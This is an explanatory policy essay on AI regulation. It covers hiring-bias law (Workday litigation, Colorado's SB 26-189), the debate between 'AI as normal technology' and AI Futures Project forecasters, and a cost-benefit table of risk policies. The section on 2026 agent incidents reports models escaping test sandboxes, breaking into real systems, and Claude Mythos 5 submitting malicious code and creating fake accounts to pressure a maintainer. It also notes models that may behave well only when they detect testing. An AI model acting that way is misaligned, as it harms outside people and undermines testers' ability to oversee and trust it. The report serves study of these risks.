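| Bans | No emotion detection, social scoring or AI denials of health insurance claims |
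| Duties on developers | Publish details of training data and tell customers about known risks |
| Duties on organisations that use AI | Give people a right to override its decisions |
| Testing | Independent tests throughout a system's life, including before each use goes live |
| Data and surveillance | No setting of prices or wages from surveillance data, and no selling of data about workers to outside firms |
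| Competition | Separate cloud computing from the rest of the largest technology companies |
| Workers and residents | Councils of affected people with a say in whether to use a system, and public hearings on data centres |

AI Now prefers bans to audits and risk assessments, which it says have often strengthened the largest companies and work only if the regulator is capable. A ban is simpler to enforce, but legislators still have to define what it covers, such as whether "emotion detection" includes software that detects when a lorry driver is getting drowsy.

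Andreessen's firm has argued that governments should regulate the use of AI but not its development, while AI Now wants duties at every stage.

Some of the roadmap needs no new law. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company, stopped the rollout of software that, according to AI Now, underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. In Pennsylvania, a union and the governor agreed on a board of workers to oversee the state's generative AI tools. These workers knew what the software did and had the power to object. Job applicants usually have neither that knowledge nor that power, so the roadmap is harder to apply to hiring.

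### What existing law has achieved

The Federal Trade Commission has already used consumer law to make companies delete improperly obtained data and the AI models trained on it. It did this with Everalbum, a photo app, and Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. AI Now points out that this remedy dates from the first Trump administration. In 2023, a federal case against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings to improve Alexa ended in a court order.

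These cases were about how a company obtained or kept its data, and misconduct of that kind is usually easier to prove than discrimination. They also depended on investigators who understood the technology. As of January 2025, AI Now knew of only two federal enforcement agencies with that expertise, and both have since lost many of their technical staff.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how slow a discrimination case can be. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the man who sued the company in 2023 says its AI blocked him from over 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join his age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did.

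In June 2026 Workday argued, in a lawsuit alleging bias in its AI hiring tools, that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this "odd" because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of every other state (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). That month the court refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, a decision that Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) calls a warning to employers. The plaintiffs now also want to sue on behalf of Black applicants and other groups (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

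Workday replied in November that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday also argues in its filings that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the AI features ever scored them. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. The plaintiffs have used existing law to keep a software company in court for more than three years, but no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

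### Hiring rules at the end of 2026

Colorado's SB 205, the 2024 law that the federal moratorium would have suspended, never took effect. The legislature delayed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final Senate vote on the new law was 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider concern about overregulation, including Trump's campaign to override state laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that pressure from industry and the administration may be working. If so, the campaign for preemption weakened the best-known state law on AI discrimination without an act of Congress. But Governor Polis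 had asked for a uniform federal approach, so he may have needed little persuading.

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act could still be delayed. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original act in April, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that the case might delay the replacement too. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the new law's start date.

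New York City's Local Law 144 already requires a yearly bias audit of hiring software, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, although the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this the strictest state provision on employers' liability, though Colorado's law contains a very similar clause. The EU's duties for hiring software do not begin until December 2027.

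### A rejected applicant

Suppose a 52-year-old woman applies for a job. The employer's software ranks her 180th out of 200 applicants, and the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications.

In Connecticut today, an employer can't answer an age discrimination claim by blaming its software. But a rejected applicant still has to prove discrimination, and a rejection letter provides little evidence.

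In Colorado she would get more information if she applied in February 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" an important decision, which includes ranking candidates. A tool that only summarises CVs for a recruiter would fall outside it. The employer would owe her the following:

1. Before using the software, it must tell her. A prominent notice or link near the application form is enough.
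2. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also tell her how to find out the software's name and developer, and what types of personal data it used.
3. If she asks, it must explain how she can correct factual errors, such as a missing qualification. She has no right to correct a score or a prediction.
4. If she asks, a trained person with authority to change the decision must review it without simply deferring to the software. The employer owes her this only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

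The developer must tell the employer the software's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it. Both companies must keep records for at least three years.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work and assumed it would require two-fifths of a full-time post.

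A job applicant can't sue over a missing notice but can still sue for discrimination under older laws. The court would then divide liability between the employer and the developer according to their fault. The developer would be liable only if the employer had used the software as intended.

She probably would not learn how other people of her age fared. Suppose the software passes 20 per cent of applicants under 40 but only 10 per cent of equally qualified older ones. It rejects 90 of every 100 older applicants, and would have rejected 80 if it had treated them like the younger ones. Only 10 of those 90 therefore lost out because of the difference in treatment, and she can't learn from an explanation of a single decision whether she is one of them.

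SB 205 would have required employers to assess the likely effects of their software, and those assessments might have revealed such a pattern. The new law does not require them.

### Cost and conflicting rules

Businesses say that even the narrower law demands too much and takes effect too soon. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado has not estimated compliance costs publicly and will finish its detailed rules only shortly before they apply. He asks for at least another twelve months. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that the promise is not binding.

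Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* adds that banks and other businesses fear conflicts with existing laws. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but have what Zweifel-Keegan calls "vastly different thresholds". Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), are asking Colorado for stronger rules.

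The complaint about timing is reasonable, and the state could address it by phasing in the harder duties. Legislators also dealt with some of the conflicts. For example, a lender that already sends the notice federal credit law requires may not need to send another.

The cost depends mostly on human review, because an employer that uses software to sort applicants can also use it to send notices. If an employer rejects 1,000 people and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 25 hours if 5 per cent of those people ask for one and 250 hours if half do. The higher figure could cancel much of the saving from using the software. The words "commercially reasonable" protect the employer in that case, but they may also let it refuse reviews when many people have reason to complain.

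### Defects in the underlying model

A law that puts every duty on employers can miss a fault in the software they buy. Suppose an applicant has a 3 per cent chance of success at each of 100 companies. If their recruiters decide independently, she has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if all 100 use software with the same flaw, it could rank her near the bottom every time, and each employer would see only one unremarkable rejection.

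AI Now opposes exemptions for developers for this reason. Workday disputes that its customers' systems are so alike, since each customer enables and configures the features itself. A court or an auditor would need data from many employers to find out who is right.

Colorado's law partly matches AI Now's position. It also voids contracts that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. But the developer has to disclose only the limitations it knows about, so it has little reason to look for more. Its disclosure duties also apply only if it sold, marketed or set up the software for such decisions. An employer that pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot may therefore get no documentation.

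### Remedies that arrive after the harm

By the time the applicant receives her explanation, someone else may have the job. The employer may then escape a penalty if it corrects its procedures within 60 days, and the correction helps later applicants but not her. The Workday plaintiffs have waited years, and a victory would not restore the time they spent out of work.

AI Now proposes acting earlier, with bans and with tests before anyone uses a system. Making a company delete a model also comes after the harm, but the threat of losing an expensive product may deter other companies. These replies are convincing for hiring, where regulators can learn from one case and prevent the next, but much weaker for a disaster that nobody could undo.

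### Who is allowed to measure

Documenting a harm requires data, which plaintiffs may lack. The expert for the Workday plaintiffs did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the company contained no ages, and the company now cites the missing analysis in its defence. Its absence does not show whether the software is fair or biased. New York City's bias audits would not supply an age analysis, because they cover only sex and race.

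AlgorithmWatch could test chatbots during an election because anyone can ask a chatbot a question, but it is harder for outsiders to run a thousand invented job applicants through an employer's private system. Companies sometimes resist even basic disclosure. AI Now says that national security concerns helped to stop a Virginia bill on data-centre transparency, although legislators never discussed that version on the record.

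Loi and colleagues criticise longtermists for favouring what is easy to quantify. A policy based on documented harms can have a similar bias if it covers only harms that companies have recorded or well-funded researchers have studied. Incident reports would help, but Colorado's law does not require employers to report discrimination they discover.

Independent testing is the best reply, but it conflicts with another of the critics' aims, AI Now's call for companies to collect less personal data, because testers need to know applicants' ages and races to find age or race discrimination. As one compromise, applicants could voluntarily give these details to an outside auditor, who would keep them from the employer and delete them after the test.

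## Resilience, precaution and the question of waiting for evidence

Enforcing the law after a harm is little help against a disaster that nobody can undo. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments can prepare for such disasters without first agreeing on how likely they are. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reply that some choices involve real trade-offs, which governments can't weigh without considering how bad and how likely the danger is.

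### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that it will probably change society about as slowly as earlier technologies did. They still consider it important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet. They reject both utopian and catastrophic predictions because these treat AI as something like a separate species.

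Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station opened, because their owners had to redesign them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A program for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

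Narayanan and Kapoor are also fairly calm about the risk of losing control of AI. They expect organisations to give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a system that takes orders too literally should fail early. For example, if a robot is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and steals them, its owner will switch it off long before letting it run a factory. This gradual approach works for mistakes that people can see, but less well for a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it. They accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, and they treat it as an engineering problem.

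In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend that governments build resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm from any source. They describe many of the measures as "no regret" policies, which help whether or not superintelligence arrives, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. They also favour open models and more competition, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

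They oppose most attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, such as licences or bans on open models. A model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, so they would rather improve spam filters and browsers than restrict the model. Their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that a restriction can give defenders only the few months by which open models trail the best closed ones. Keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer would require governments to control what companies release and what researchers publish.

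In the same essay they suggest three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs stronger justification: it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from the public a month later seems to show all three.

Resilience requires hospitals, power companies, several federal agencies and Congress all to act, whereas a president can restrict one company in a day. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this weakness and want the government to get better at ordinary policymaking, but a danger that arrives within a few years may not leave time for that.

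Their argument also gives little support to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. A review in Jotwell, a journal that discusses recent legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### What changed in November 2026

In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." He sounds less relaxed in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay he published with Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani on 10 November 2026 to announce a new research organisation. The essay calls advanced AI transformative and describes resilience as the most neglected defence against its risks (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026).

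The 2025 essay had already called electricity "transformative", so the word is a smaller concession than it seems. The bigger change concerns AI that automates AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought such automation would increase gradually, and saw no need to look beyond the world they described. Kapoor and colleagues now take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues think AI has progressed much faster on tasks where success is easy to check than on open-ended ones.

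Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and still prefer resilience to restricting models. But they now also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, they think that people who point out how clinical trials slow cures should also ask how to make the trials faster. They also complain about resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Some of the reforms they have in mind might well be deregulation.

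### Whether "speculative" risks can wait

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replied to the 2025 essay. Its forecasters expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. They also thought the most aggressive users would determine how fast AI spreads. A slow hospital committee, for example, matters less if its doctors already use a chatbot, and they cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

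Much of the policy dispute is about the word "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is zero and more research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor say nuclear war is different because more careful observation can't resolve the uncertainty about it. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions on a disastrous scale, as speculative.

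The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. In both cases someone with perfect foreknowledge would say 0 or 100 per cent, and everyone else has to use judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how AI will affect social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either.

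The AI Futures Project also compares setting speculative risks aside to a mistake people made in early March 2020. Some saw how fast the new coronavirus was spreading and expected a pandemic. Others thought that prediction relied on too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China. The AI Futures Project says the second group treated great uncertainty as safety. It anticipates the reply that many scares come to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and says it asks only for ordinary judgement about uncertain risks.

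This is a good objection to ignoring the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite recommend that. They want governments to pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty. In their asteroid example, this was enough because the astronomers had seven years left and could keep measuring. If the decisive measurement had been due only a week before the impact, someone would have had to start building a defence much earlier.

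The AI Futures Project thinks preparation should begin before the danger is immediate, even if transformative AI is 25 or 50 years away. Similarly, we now wish doctors had prescribed fewer antibiotics decades ago, before so many bacteria became resistant. The forecasters accept that distant dangers are harder to foresee and that early work is more likely to be wasted, but they don't think it is worthless.

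Critics also object that resilience may not protect against misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. This might fail if the defenders' AI were also misaligned, because both systems could work against the people using them. Resilience is therefore better protection against criminals who use AI than against AI that nobody controls.

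Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. This argument doesn't depend on estimating risk. The forecasters reply that laws against AI bias might fail the same test. This objection is only partly fair, since lawmakers can point to past cases of discrimination, even if people disagree about what counts as bias.

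The two sides agree on a surprising amount. Both want transparency, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project calls its opponents "maybe 75% allies". A joint article by members of both camps, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (November 2025), says that AI should not control critical systems on its own or improve itself unmonitored.

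### Laws that produce evidence

Opponents of SB 1047 said that California should wait for better science. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that industries have used this argument before. In the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, calls for evidence-based policy helped delay regulation and protect companies. Casper and colleagues still consider evidence essential, so they want the first AI rules to help people identify and study risks. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more to meet them.

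The comparison with tobacco has limits. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and fossil fuel companies' internal reports later predicted severe harm from climate change. These industries were disputing or hiding existing evidence, but nobody has comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe. The history is therefore a better argument for making companies disclose what they know than for banning something because of a forecast.

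Companies can also influence which evidence exists. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that organisations cite in comments to US agencies. It describes how a regulated industry can gain control of decisions by supplying so much technical material that officials depend on it. Researchers whose earlier work the study draws on accuse AI companies of following the tobacco and oil industries by funding academics and controlling the data and computing power that research requires.

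A law can correct some of this by requiring companies to publish their test results and report accidents. It can also protect outside researchers, who have to try to break a model's safeguards to find out whether they work. Many companies' terms of service forbid this, so researchers who do it risk losing access or being sued. California took a similar view when it based SB 53 on its experts' report.

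Legislators could also decide in advance how to respond if certain evidence appeared. For example, a law might require outside audits as soon as tests show that a model gives a novice much more help with a biological weapon than a search engine does. People who disagree about whether that will ever happen could still vote for the same law.

A large drawback of collecting evidence first is that powerful AI may arrive before the stricter rules do. Dario Amodei favours transparency laws now and stricter rules once those laws have produced evidence, but Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that he also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years. Legislators could easily spend that long on the first law. This approach is more consistent for someone who expects slow progress.

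### A review of 81 papers

The scholarship on existential risk is weak in places. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 publications. They removed duplicates and papers that dealt with the subject only briefly, then analysed the remaining 81.

Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support, including growth models that assume ever faster progress and speculative calculations of when AI might become uncontrollable. Some papers link the danger to consciousness, and one stipulates that AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Few discuss who would own the necessary data centres, or what governments and companies would be doing in the meantime. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to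 the conditions it would require.

This is useful advice, but the review is a poor guide to the strongest arguments for the danger. It covers only peer-reviewed papers, though Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Showing that a paper about conscious machines is weak also doesn't refute an argument that doesn't mention consciousness. Their claim that Andreessen and Thiel helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policymaking is doubtful too, because both men attack people who warn about that risk.

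They also say that nobody can prove or disprove claims about these futures, only judge them as more or less plausible. That may still be true of extinction, but since their search, evidence has appeared for some of the conditions they wanted researchers to examine.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In early 2025 an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the risks with only partial evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test and broke into Hugging Face. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) considers science-fiction scenarios unhelpful for policy, but he accepts that AI systems hacking their way out is plausible and already happening. As a lawyer who sues AI companies over copyright, he has little reason to promote their products.

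Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, one more than it first reported. All four happened during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the fourth case. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

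That same July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found data leaving one of its own test systems. The institute had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of 122 attempts, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so once.

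In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The project did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their usual safeguards against hacking, and it accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

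One possible excuse is that the models thought everyone involved was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

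These cases show that models from at least two companies have attacked real outsiders without anyone asking them to, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Mythos 5 did it in 21 per cent of its attempts at the institute's test, which was a hacking exercise with the safeguards off. Anthropic found four cases in 481 million records, but the model had no internet access in a vast number of those records.

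The cases also leave most of the steps to a catastrophe untested. To cause one, a model would have to keep going while people tried to stop it, gain resources they could not take back, and do harm on an enormous scale. In these incidents the models were pursuing short tasks set by testers, and nothing suggests they had any longer plan. Ordinary defences also helped Hugging Face stop the attack on its systems, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. But the failure of attacks in 2026 is limited reassurance about more capable models.

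It is hard even to tell whether the problem is getting better. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models realising they were being tested. If the models did realise, good test results may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

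Testers also depend on companies for access to their models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company bypassed the institute for the first time in September, when it launched that model without sending it there for testing. Voluntary testing produced some of the best evidence of 2026, but a company can stop taking part when a new model makes that evidence more valuable.

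### Which policies depend on the forecast

A simple calculation shows how much a government can decide without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, more than eight times what the world produces in a year. The other numbers are also invented:

- Incident reporting costs $1 billion, prevents $2 billion of ordinary accidents and removes 1 per cent of whatever risk of catastrophe exists.
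- Stronger cyber defence costs $50 billion, prevents $80 billion of ordinary hacking and removes 2 per cent of the risk.
- A one-year pause in AI development costs $3 trillion in delayed benefits, prevents no ordinary harm and removes 10 per cent of the risk.

The table shows each policy's net benefit in billions of dollars. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 trillion. The pause reduces that loss by a tenth, or $1 trillion, but costs $3 trillion, for a net loss of $2 trillion.

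| Chance of catastrophe | Incident reporting | Cyber defence | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +2 | +32 | −2,990 |
| 0.1% | +11 | +50 | −2,900 |
| 1% | +101 | +230 | −2,000 |
| 10% | +1,001 | +2,030 | +7,000 |

Incident reporting and cyber defence are worthwhile in every row, so both Andreessen and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who puts the risk of extinction above 10 per cent, could support them. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of a catastrophe is above 3 per cent. If a pause removed half the risk instead of a tenth, the threshold would fall to 0.6 per cent. If it increased the risk by driving the work to less careful developers, no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

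The first two policies are worthwhile whatever the chance of a catastrophe, because they prevent enough ordinary harm to cover their cost. If cyber defence prevented only $40 billion of damage from ordinary hacking, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a catastrophe were above 0.05 per cent. A resilience policy is therefore "no regret" only if its ordinary benefits cover its cost.

"No regret" policies may not be enough either. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, incident reporting and cyber defence together reduce it only to about 9.7 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that governments should start with these policies, and the AI Futures Project can reasonably reply that most of the danger would remain.

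On the same numbers, waiting for evidence can make sense. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, and a year of incident reports would reveal which. Pausing now would lose $2,900 billion if the risk is low and gain $7,000 billion if it is high, an average gain of $2,050 billion. Waiting, then pausing only if the risk proves high, would gain an average of $3,500 billion, half of $7,000 billion, provided that the later pause works just as well.

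Waiting is therefore better unless there is more than about a 41 per cent chance that the evidence will arrive too late for a pause to help. People who expect AI to change the world over decades will think that chance is low, while people who expect it to start improving itself soon may think it is much higher. The government would also gain nothing by waiting if a year of reports left everyone as uncertain as before.
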